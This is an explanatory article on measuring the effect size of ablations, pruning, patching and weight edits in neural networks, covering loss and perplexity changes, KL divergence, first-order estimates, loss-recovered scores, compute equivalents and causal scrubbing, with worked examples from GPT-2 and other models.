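# Measuring the effect size of ablations, pruning and edits in neural networks

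## What is measured when a network is changed

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and nobody decides in advance what each part will do. To find out, researchers often change part of a trained network and record how its outputs change. They might overwrite the output of one component, delete a fraction of the weights, or rewrite the weights that store a fact. Each of these is an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's activations (the numbers it computes for each input) or to its weights (the numbers set by training, which stay the same for every input). Researchers compare the changed network's outputs with those from the clean run, in which the unmodified network processes the same inputs. An effect size is a number that measures how much the two sets of outputs differ.

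People measure effect size for different reasons. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, the effect of removing a component is evidence about what the component does. Engineers who prune a network to reduce the compute it needs hope for an effect near zero. Someone who edits a stored fact wants a large effect on that fact and none anywhere else. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early example of measuring such effects in language models, searched for the neurons and attention heads that carry gender bias. It edited the gender in a prompt, copied one component's value from a run on the edited prompt into a run on the original, and measured how far the output shifted.

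### From text to logits, probabilities and loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer takes these vectors as input and adds something to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still commonly used in this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Head 10.7" means head 7 of layer 10, with both numbers counted from zero.

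After the last layer the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with a four-word vocabulary and the text "So long and thanks for".

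| Next word | Logit | Probability | Loss if this word comes next (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.51 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged, but adding 1 to a single logit changes all four probabilities because they share a denominator.

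The last column follows from the other two. The loss of a language model is its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. For a text with $T$ predictions it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. It is calculated here with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. One nat is the loss on a token to which the model gave probability $1/e$, about 37%, and it equals about 1.44 bits. The 0.81 nats for "all" are therefore about 1.17 bits.

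### The interventions

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with a value that carries no information about the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the model run on input $x$ with the output of component $A$ set to $a$, which gives compact definitions of the three common kinds:

- Zero ablation sets $a = 0$.
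- Mean ablation sets $a$ to the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets $a$ to the component's output on another input, drawn at random and independently of $x$.

The three can give quite different effects for the same component.

Activation patching also replaces an activation with one from another input, but the researcher chooses that input, and the choice determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds the components that deal with the language. Researchers use the names loosely, and the same paper lists resample ablation as another name for patching.

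Steering adds a direction to the activations, usually at one layer, to push the outputs a particular way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses such an addition to carry the state behind a "Yes" answer over into a conversation where the model had answered "No". Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a whole component. If $h$ is the activation and $u$ a direction of length one, the operation is

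$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h \cdot u) - m\big)\,u$$

It sets the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ to a reference value $m$ and leaves the rest of $h$ alone.

Patching, steering and the three kinds of ablation act only during a run and leave the network intact, while pruning and weight edits persist after it. Pruning removes weights or whole components such as heads, usually many at a time, to make the network smaller or faster while preserving its behaviour. A weight edit changes the weights to alter one specific behaviour or fact, for example to make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

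### Four choices and a subtraction

To get an effect size out of any of these, a researcher chooses an intervention, a set of inputs $D$, a quantity $m$ to read off the output, and a way $S$ to summarise that quantity over the inputs. The effect is the summary for the changed network $f'$ minus the summary for the clean network $f$:

$$\Delta = S_{x \in D}\big[m(f'(x))\big] - S_{x \in D}\big[m(f(x))\big]$$

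Li and Janson define a component's importance as the ablated model's score minus the full model's, with a loss as the score. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) subtracts in the opposite order, clean minus ablated, with benchmark performance as the score. A positive number means damage in both papers only because the order of subtraction and the direction of the score are both reversed, so interpreting the sign of a published effect requires checking both. Subtracting input by input and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first when the average is a mean, but generally not when it is a median. If the quantity is itself a distance from the clean outputs, its clean value is zero and no subtraction is needed.

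Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is an example of how much the measured effect depends on these choices. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it makes on a matching prompt with three unrelated names. The model then favoured the correct name over the wrong one by a wider margin than before, which suggests that the head normally reduces the model's preference for the correct name.

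In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) applied mean ablation to the same head on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. The loss increased, so the head helps on this text.

Three of the four choices differ between these two experiments, so it is hard to tell from the numbers alone why the results disagree. The mechanism that McDougall and colleagues found suggests that the difference in inputs is responsible. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour a second "love", and lowering its logit helps the model predict "war". In the Mary prompt, the repeated token is the right answer, so much the same behaviour makes the prediction worse.

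The choice of what to measure affects the result even when the inputs stay fixed. The head lowers the right name's score on the name prompts, but not enough to change the model's top prediction. Removing the head clearly changes the gap between the two names' scores, but a researcher who recorded only the top answer would see no effect.

"Removing head 10.7" does not specify which of the head's downstream connections to cut. Head 11.10, one layer later, also suppresses copying, and it does so more strongly when its input lacks the output of 10.7. McDougall and colleagues ablated all the paths by which 10.7 influences the output through later components, then repeated the experiment with the path into 11.10 left intact. The loss rose about twice as much when that path was also cut. Yet the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the clean and changed output probabilities, hardly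 differed between the two experiments, which surprised them.

The size of the effect also depends on which completions are averaged. The 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect account for half of its loss-reducing effect across the dataset, so the average reduction on them is about ten times the overall average. Both averages are correct, but someone who read only the overall one could wrongly conclude that the head helps a little everywhere.

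### How often the choices matter

The same sensitivity appears in cases less unusual than this head, sometimes because of details that papers don't normally report. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. The code overwrote a head-sized slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads together, so the slice held a bit of every head. On a simple copying task, Huang compared this code with a corrected version that zeroes the head before the mixing. A methods section would describe both versions as "we zero-ablated each head", but the effects of the 144 heads under the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

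The inputs include the text positions where the effect is measured, and the summary includes any rescaling. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) gives a case where rescaling reverses a conclusion. The experiments ablated directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active directions, and compared the rarest of them with matched directions from a partly random control. The learned directions had about 0.68 times the raw effect of the controls, but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activations. Both calculations used the same directions and controls, and both confidence intervals excluded a ratio of one.

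In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind the name prompts in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Automated searches find circuits by estimating the effects of interventions on thousands of connections and keeping those with large effects. Mahale reduced each circuit to a short claim about where in the network the behaviour sits and how large the circuit is. Only 7,561 combinations gave a claim, and two of these picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. Of the two most common claims, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only to 59%.

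That figure should be read with some caution because it covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations were dropped because no circuit met the threshold. The dropped combinations were spread very unevenly across the four metrics, so about half of the remaining claims come from a single metric. The figure also describes circuits, which combine many effect sizes, and a single ablation has fewer possible sources of error. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify leaving the choices unstated, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes is common for both replacement values and metrics.

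### Three questions for one number

Changing a network raises three separate questions: how far the outputs moved, whether they got better or worse, and whether the changed component matters more than others would. A single effect size is not enough to answer all three, though researchers tend to use one that way.

If an intervention swaps the logits of "your" and "that" in the four-word vocabulary, the outputs change. But if the next word is "all", the loss is still 0.81 nats, because the swap leaves both the logit of "all" and the denominator of the softmax unchanged. The average loss can also stay the same when an intervention improves some predictions and worsens others by the same amount. A distance between the clean and changed outputs would detect all of these changes, but it has no sign, so it can't distinguish improvement from harm. For head 10.7, it would be positive on both the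 name prompts and web text, even though removing the head helps on one and harms on the other.

Judging whether a change makes a network better or worse requires a standard of correctness. The two in common use are the true next token and the clean model's own prediction, which Li and Janson prefer. An ablated model can score better than the original against true answers on a narrow task if the removed part was interfering. This can't happen when the standard is the clean model's predictions, because no model matches them better than the clean model itself. Although loss against those predictions is called performance, it measures how far the outputs moved.

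Judging whether a component matters more than others requires a reference distribution, which is the set of effects from many comparable interventions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five attention heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on those problems by about 41%. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6% on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. The 41% drop is therefore far above the random average, while a 10% drop, which might look large on its own, would be within one standard deviation of it.

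## Change in loss and perplexity

The most direct effect size for a language model is the change in its loss from the clean network $f$ to the changed network $f'$, measured on the same tokens:

$$\Delta L = L(f') - L(f)$$

The change in loss is measured in nats per token, and a positive value means the intervention made the model worse at predicting the next token. Papers on pruning and compression often report perplexity instead, which is $\text{PPL} = e^{L}$. Perplexity equals the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need*). A model with a perplexity of 20 does as well as one that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one.

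Dividing the changed perplexity by the clean one gives

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(f')}{\text{PPL}(f)} = \frac{e^{L(f')}}{e^{L(f)}} = e^{\Delta L}$$

The change in loss therefore determines the ratio of the perplexities, whatever the loss was to begin with. It doesn't determine their difference:

| Clean loss | Changed loss | Clean perplexity | Changed perplexity | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
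| 3.0 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 2.1 | 1.105 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 1.105 |

A report that perplexity "rose by 2.1" is hard to interpret without the starting value. The loss increases by 0.1 nats if perplexity started at 20.1, and by about 0.57 nats if it started at 2.72. For small changes, the ratio of new to original perplexity is close to $1 + \Delta L$, so an increase of 0.01 nats means about 1% more perplexity. The evaluation program in llama.cpp, software for running compressed language models, prints the ratio of the original and compressed perplexities alongside the KL divergence, according to Debian's copy of its documentation.

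### Gains and losses that cancel

The change in loss has a sign, so it can show that removing part of a network helped. But improvements at some positions can cancel out harm at others in the average. Suppose an ablation doubles the probability of the correct token at half of the positions and halves it at the rest. The loss changes by 0.69 nats at every position, but the average change is zero.

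Dutta and colleagues found something similar in quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. They compared four quantization schemes with the 16-bit model, token by token, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The log-probabilities of the correct tokens looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the average log-probability and perplexity unchanged, but the quality of generated text falls as the noise grows. They weren't sure that such noise describes compression accurately, and it may not, because random noise in the logits would also increase the softmax denominator on average and so raise the loss a little. Still, a perplexity ratio near one is weak evidence that a model behaves as before.

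Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the sign. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) compared signed and absolute scores for choosing which parts of an image classifier to remove. Using the signed score favours removing parts whose absence lowers the loss, while using the absolute score favours removing parts whose absence changes the loss little in either direction. The absolute score gave better accuracy, which is a little surprising if the aim is to minimise the loss.

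### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic's interpretability team, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the size of an effect and its sign separately. Their transformer has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, small enough to list every direct connection. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a trained substitute that computes roughly the same output from 4,096 rarely active features. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get one number, which they call a virtual weight, for each direct connection, such as one from an input token to an output logit.

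There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. All of them depend on the same 256 dimensions of the residual stream, so training can't set each one independently, and some may be large only as a side effect of others. Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores to find out which ones are useful.

A weight's effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it:

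$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, $p$ is the vector of output probabilities, and $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance over tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the softmax, which gives the Fisher estimate its name.

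The formula follows from the softmax. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) derives it for pruned models. If an intervention shifts the logits by $\Delta z$, the new probabilities are $q_i = p_i e^{\Delta z_i} / \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\Delta z}]$. Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\Delta z}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

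The average shift drops out because only differences between logits matter. The approximation holds for small shifts. In the random-noise experiments in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), the divergence followed this approximation up to about 0.25 nats, far more than a single virtual weight causes.

For a weight $w$ that feeds only one logit $j$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2\, \mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)]$, where $s$ is the activation at the weight's source. If token $j$ is never plausible when the source is active, $p_j$ is close to zero and even a large weight has almost no effect on the loss.

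A weight's helpfulness is the average change in loss when that weight is absent, which is $\Delta L$ for ablating it alone. A positive value means the weight helps.

The four-word vocabulary from the previous section shows how the two scores are related. Suppose a weight contributes 0.2 to the logit of "all", which has probability 0.44. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.116 nats when "all" comes next and lowers it by 0.084 nats when another word does. If "all" comes next 44% of the time, as the model predicts, the average change is an increase of 0.0049 nats. The effectiveness formula gives the same figure, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 \times 0.44 \times 0.56 = 0.0049$, because KL divergence is the average change in loss on text that follows the model's own probabilities. Real text may not follow those probabilities, and the weight's helpfulness then changes while its effectiveness stays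 at 0.0049 nats. The helpfulness is +0.036 nats if "all" comes next 60% of the time and −0.024 nats if it comes next 30% of the time.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight affects the output, it increases the loss. But it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model keep the logit of "utions" low. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which is a more common continuation.

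The same pattern mostly held in a sample of 1,111 weights. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight in this model is helpful, but moderate effectiveness is not evidence either way.

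Measuring the sign of a weight's average effect on loss takes a lot of compute because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and these effects cancel. The change in loss varied widely around zero between batches of 16,384 tokens, even for weights with a clearly positive average. Turner and colleagues averaged over a billion tokens per weight, which was feasible only for a sample of the weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness.

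Effectiveness is cheap enough to compute for every weight, so they used it to decide what to prune and then measured the loss on held-out text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.000146 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.0107 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.0702 | 7.3% |

Turner and colleagues round the last two losses to 0.01 and 0.1 nats in their introduction. The model's loss before pruning was 3.38 nats, so removing 85% of the weights raises its perplexity from about 29.4 to 31.5. Pruning by size did much worse at every level. The remaining 15% still comes to about 50 million weights, many more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would allow much more pruning, and suspect that the way they divided the model into tokens and features is the bigger obstacle.

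It is unclear how far this generalises, because the model is tiny and has no normalisation layers, and the scores don't scale easily to large models. Each virtual weight is also a product of several matrices, so no edit to the original parameters removes only that virtual weight.

### Estimating an effect without running the ablation

Measuring every effect directly takes a separate run for each component, which is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for millions of weights or features. The usual shortcut is a Taylor expansion. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss, $a$ a component's activation in the clean run, and $\delta$ the change that the intervention makes to it. For zero ablation, $\delta = -a$. Then

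$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where the gradient $\nabla M$ contains the first derivatives and the Hessian $H$ the second derivatives. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. A single forward and backward pass therefore gives a first-order estimate for every component at once. When $\delta$ comes from a second input, researchers call this attribution patching.

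For small changes to weights, the first-order term in the average loss tends to vanish, leaving the second-order term, because training follows the gradient of the average loss toward a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The 0.0049 nats in the four-word example are a second-order change. The first-order changes in that example are about +0.111 nats when "all" comes next and −0.089 nats otherwise, and they average to exactly zero when the text matches the model's probabilities.

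First-order estimates are informative for activations on individual inputs because training doesn't bring the gradient to zero for each text separately. Some change to the activations would nearly always improve the prediction of a particular token. Averaging the estimates over the training data can make them cancel, because scaling a neuron's output has the same effect as scaling its outgoing weights, and training brings the average gradient for those weights close to zero. Molchanov and colleagues noticed this and took the absolute value for each example before averaging. If the first-order terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average is zero but their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.8\sigma$.

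Pruning researchers worked out most of these ideas decades ago. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) scored each unit of a network by its relevance. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, which is the same subtraction as $\Delta L$. To avoid removing every unit in turn, Mozer and Smolensky attached a gate to each unit, set to one in normal operation and zero to remove the unit, and estimated relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to the gate.

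Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), dropped the first-order term because they assumed training had converged, and estimated the increase in error from deleting a weight $u_k$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error for that weight. They also assumed that the increases from separate deletions add up. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted error agreed well with the actual error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the deletions interact. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also included the second derivatives for pairs of weights. Effectiveness derives directly from these scores, as Turner and colleagues note, because at a minimum the curvature of the loss matches the Fisher information on average.

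### How accurate the estimates are

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared first-order estimates with real effects for latents, the individual features a sparse autoencoder learns. On short tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The errors below are in standard deviations of that log-probability within each task.

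| Model | Ablations | Correct sign | Correlation with real effect | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 0.60 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.009 |

The estimates nearly always had the correct sign. Their sizes were reliable in GPT-2 and Llama but much less so in the two Gemma models. A linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the latent's activation varies with the output across prompts, got the sign right only 17–35% of the time. It failed largely because it used only the last position in the prompt and predicted no change for latents that were inactive there.

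The accuracy of these estimates also depends on the size of the intervention. When Guo and colleagues steered along latents by a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimates matched the measured effects almost perfectly. When the step was as large as the latent's maximum activation, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for 4–24% of the latents picked by a standard selection method. At five times that step, the error was that large for 65–74% of them.

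The effects of attention heads can be harder to estimate than these averages suggest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest effect on the name prompts, but the first-order estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. A researcher who ran real ablations only on the top 20 by estimate would have missed it.

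Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinearities in later parts of the network, not in the component itself. Adding the second-order term can reduce the error, but takes roughly three times as much computation as a backward pass for each component. On the name prompts in GPT-2, the error fell from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the change into five smaller steps and corrected each one. In Pythia-410M, however, a single second-order step on the same task increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activations was too large for the expansion. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, even the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

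A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term can indicate a bad estimate. The ratio was 1.32 for head 4.11, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. First-order estimates are therefore a reasonable way to choose which ablations to run, but an effect size used to support a claim about a particular component should be measured by running the ablation.

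## Scaled changes in loss

An increase in loss of 0.3 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.35 in any model, but this isn't enough to judge whether the damage is serious. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found it hard to tell from raw changes in loss how good a result was in absolute terms. To address this, researchers usually divide the change by a larger difference in loss and report a percentage.

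Most of these percentages come from work on sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation using a few active latents. To test whether the approximation keeps the information needed for the model's predictions, researchers splice in the autoencoder, replacing the activations at one place in the network with its approximations, and measure the loss. The same scaling works for other interventions, such as pruning or ablating a head.

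### Loss recovered

The most common scaled score compares the intervention with a more destructive one at the same place, the baseline. If $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss under the baseline, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L(f')}{L_{\text{base}} - L(f)} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{base}} - L(f)}$$

Computing a scaled change in loss takes three runs over the same text: one clean, one with the intervention and one with the baseline. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses zero ablation as the baseline. On this scale, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 100%.

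The denominator, which is the gap between the baseline loss and the clean loss, largely determines the score even though it doesn't depend on the intervention under test. In an invented example, a model has a clean loss of 3.0 nats, and an intervention raises this to 3.3. Mean ablation at the same place raises it to 4.5, and zero ablation raises it to 13.0. The two constants in the last row of the table are also invented, and the discussion of compute below explains them.

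| Scaling | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (13.0 − 3.3) / (13.0 − 3.0) | 97% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (4.5 − 3.3) / (4.5 − 3.0) | 80% |
| Equivalent training compute | ((3.0 − 2.0) / (3.3 − 2.0))^(1/0.05) | 0.5% |

All three results describe the same 0.3 nats, and a perfect intervention would get 100% on each.

The zero-ablation score is high because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. It erases everything that the earlier layers and the token embeddings contributed, and it gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. A model that gave the same probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The zero-ablated model in the example has a higher loss than that, so replacing the whole model with uniform guessing would "recover" 22% of the loss.

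A more worrying case is an autoencoder that ignores its input and always outputs the average activation. Its output carries no information about the text, and splicing it in is the same as mean ablation. It scores 0% against mean ablation but (13.0 − 4.5) / 10.0 = 85% against zero ablation. Most of the zero-ablation score in this example therefore comes from getting the average right.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports both the raw increase in loss and loss recovered, so its results show the effect of a large gap in real models. The rows below are for one common type of autoencoder at four levels of sparsity. The perplexity column is calculated from the increase in loss.

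| Active latents per token | Increase in loss (nats) | Increase in perplexity | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.579 | 78% | 92.2% |
| 38 | 0.365 | 44% | 95.1% |
| 75 | 0.221 | 25% | 97.0% |
| 626 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 99.9% |

The first three rows imply a gap of about 7.4 nats. With a gap this large, an autoencoder that raises perplexity by 78% still scores above 90%, and quite different autoencoders score within a few points of one another. The last increase is only a rough value because it is smaller than 1/64 of a nat, the rounding step of the low-precision arithmetic used to compute these losses.

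### Compute equivalents

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but with the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues reported the 10% in their main text and put the 98.2% in a footnote, because they thought even an autoencoder that explains the model's behaviour very poorly could score highly against zero ablation.

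These two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Researchers usually describe the relationship with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute $C$:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute went into training, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. To get a compute equivalent, a researcher fits the curve, finds the compute at which it reaches the changed model's loss, and divides that by the compute at which it reaches the clean loss. The constant $k$ cancels:

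$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L(f) - E}{L(f') - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $E = 2.0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the invented example gives $(1.0/1.3)^{20} = 0.0053$, or about 0.5% of the compute. Under this law, doubling the clean model's compute would lower its loss by only 0.034 nats. An increase of 0.3 nats is equivalent to undoing the last seven and a half doublings.

The high power makes the answer sensitive to the fit. An error of 1% in the ratio inside the brackets changes the compute equivalent by about 22%, and a wrong parameter can change it much more:

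| Irreducible loss $E$ | Exponent $\alpha$ | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 7.3% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.0167 | 0.3% |

This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the two parameters partly compensate for each other in a real fit. A fit with too low an irreducible loss will usually also have too low an exponent, since it still has to match the slope of the observed losses. The last row of the table, which has the same slope at the clean loss as the first, gives a similar answer. It matters most that the fit includes models about as bad as the changed one. Otherwise the calculation extrapolates the curve, here to models with a two-hundredth of the compute. Gao and colleagues give the 10% without the scaling law behind it, so its uncertainty is hard to judge.

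In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided fitting a curve by comparing their changed model with checkpoints of the same model saved during training. When they replaced one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a transcoder, the loss rose to that of a checkpoint that had seen 25% of the training data. Splicing a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream at the same layer raised the loss further, to that of a checkpoint that had seen about 10% of the data. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to data, so these percentages are also approximate shares of compute. They are coarse because the checkpoints' loss didn't fall steadily on the prompts they used.

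Checkpoints also tend to make an intervention look better than it is. Training normally ends with progressively smaller weight updates, which lower the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved before this happens. A model given a complete training run on a quarter of the data would probably have a lower loss than the 25% checkpoint, so it would need even less data to match the changed model.

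Paulo and Belrose's experiment also shows how much an ablation's location matters. Setting the MLP's output to zero was equivalent to training on roughly 10–15% of the data. This is a milder baseline than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the stream still carries information past the missing MLP. The transcoder, at 25%, was not far above this baseline, so its loss recovered would probably be much lower than the 98.2% of GPT-4's autoencoder, even though its result is better in training equivalents.

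A compute equivalent has the advantage of using working language models as reference points, but it still describes only the average loss. GPT-4 with the autoencoder may not have the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An average increase of 0.3 nats could come from an increase of 3 nats on one token in ten, for example on all the tokens in computer code, with no change elsewhere. A model trained with less compute would instead be somewhat worse at most things. To find the effect on a particular task, researchers have to measure performance on that task. Converting the result to a compute equivalent would require a separate scaling law, and scores on a single task often improve too irregularly with compute to fit one.

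### Shuffled labels in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour. The researcher specifies which components and connections matter, then replaces the activations that shouldn't matter with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same. The score is again loss recovered, but the standard baseline shuffles the correct labels among the clean model's outputs instead of ablating the model, so each output is scored against the label of a random input.

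This baseline represents the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The model stays as confident as before while its predictions become uninformative, so the shuffled loss is higher than the loss from a suitably cautious guess made without seeing the input. For example, a small transformer was trained to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and 26% of the strings were balanced. A hypothesis about its mechanism scored 72% with a loss of 1.22 nats, but always predicting a 26% chance of balanced would have given a loss of 0.573 nats. If the clean loss was near zero, the score implies a shuffled loss of over 4 nats, which is how the hypothesis could score well despite doing worse than a constant prediction. The hypothesis might still have captured something real, because a model can be both informative and badly overconfident, but the percentage doesn't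 show whether it did.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a much stricter baseline. It studies a two-layer model with two induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. On text chosen to suit these heads, the clean loss was 0.160 nats. Running the two heads on unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213 nats. The post reports every score as a fraction of this 0.053-nat increase.

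The first hypothesis was the textbook account of induction, in which a head in the first layer passes along the identity of the previous token. It scored 35% (a loss of about 0.194). Its claims about three inputs to the heads scored 90%, 79% and 51% when tested one at a time. Three later versions included progressively more of the information that reaches the heads and scored 62%, 76% and 91%. A fourth was more specific than the third and scored 86%. With a baseline 5 nats above the clean loss, even the first hypothesis would have scored 99.3%, leaving little visible reason to improve it.

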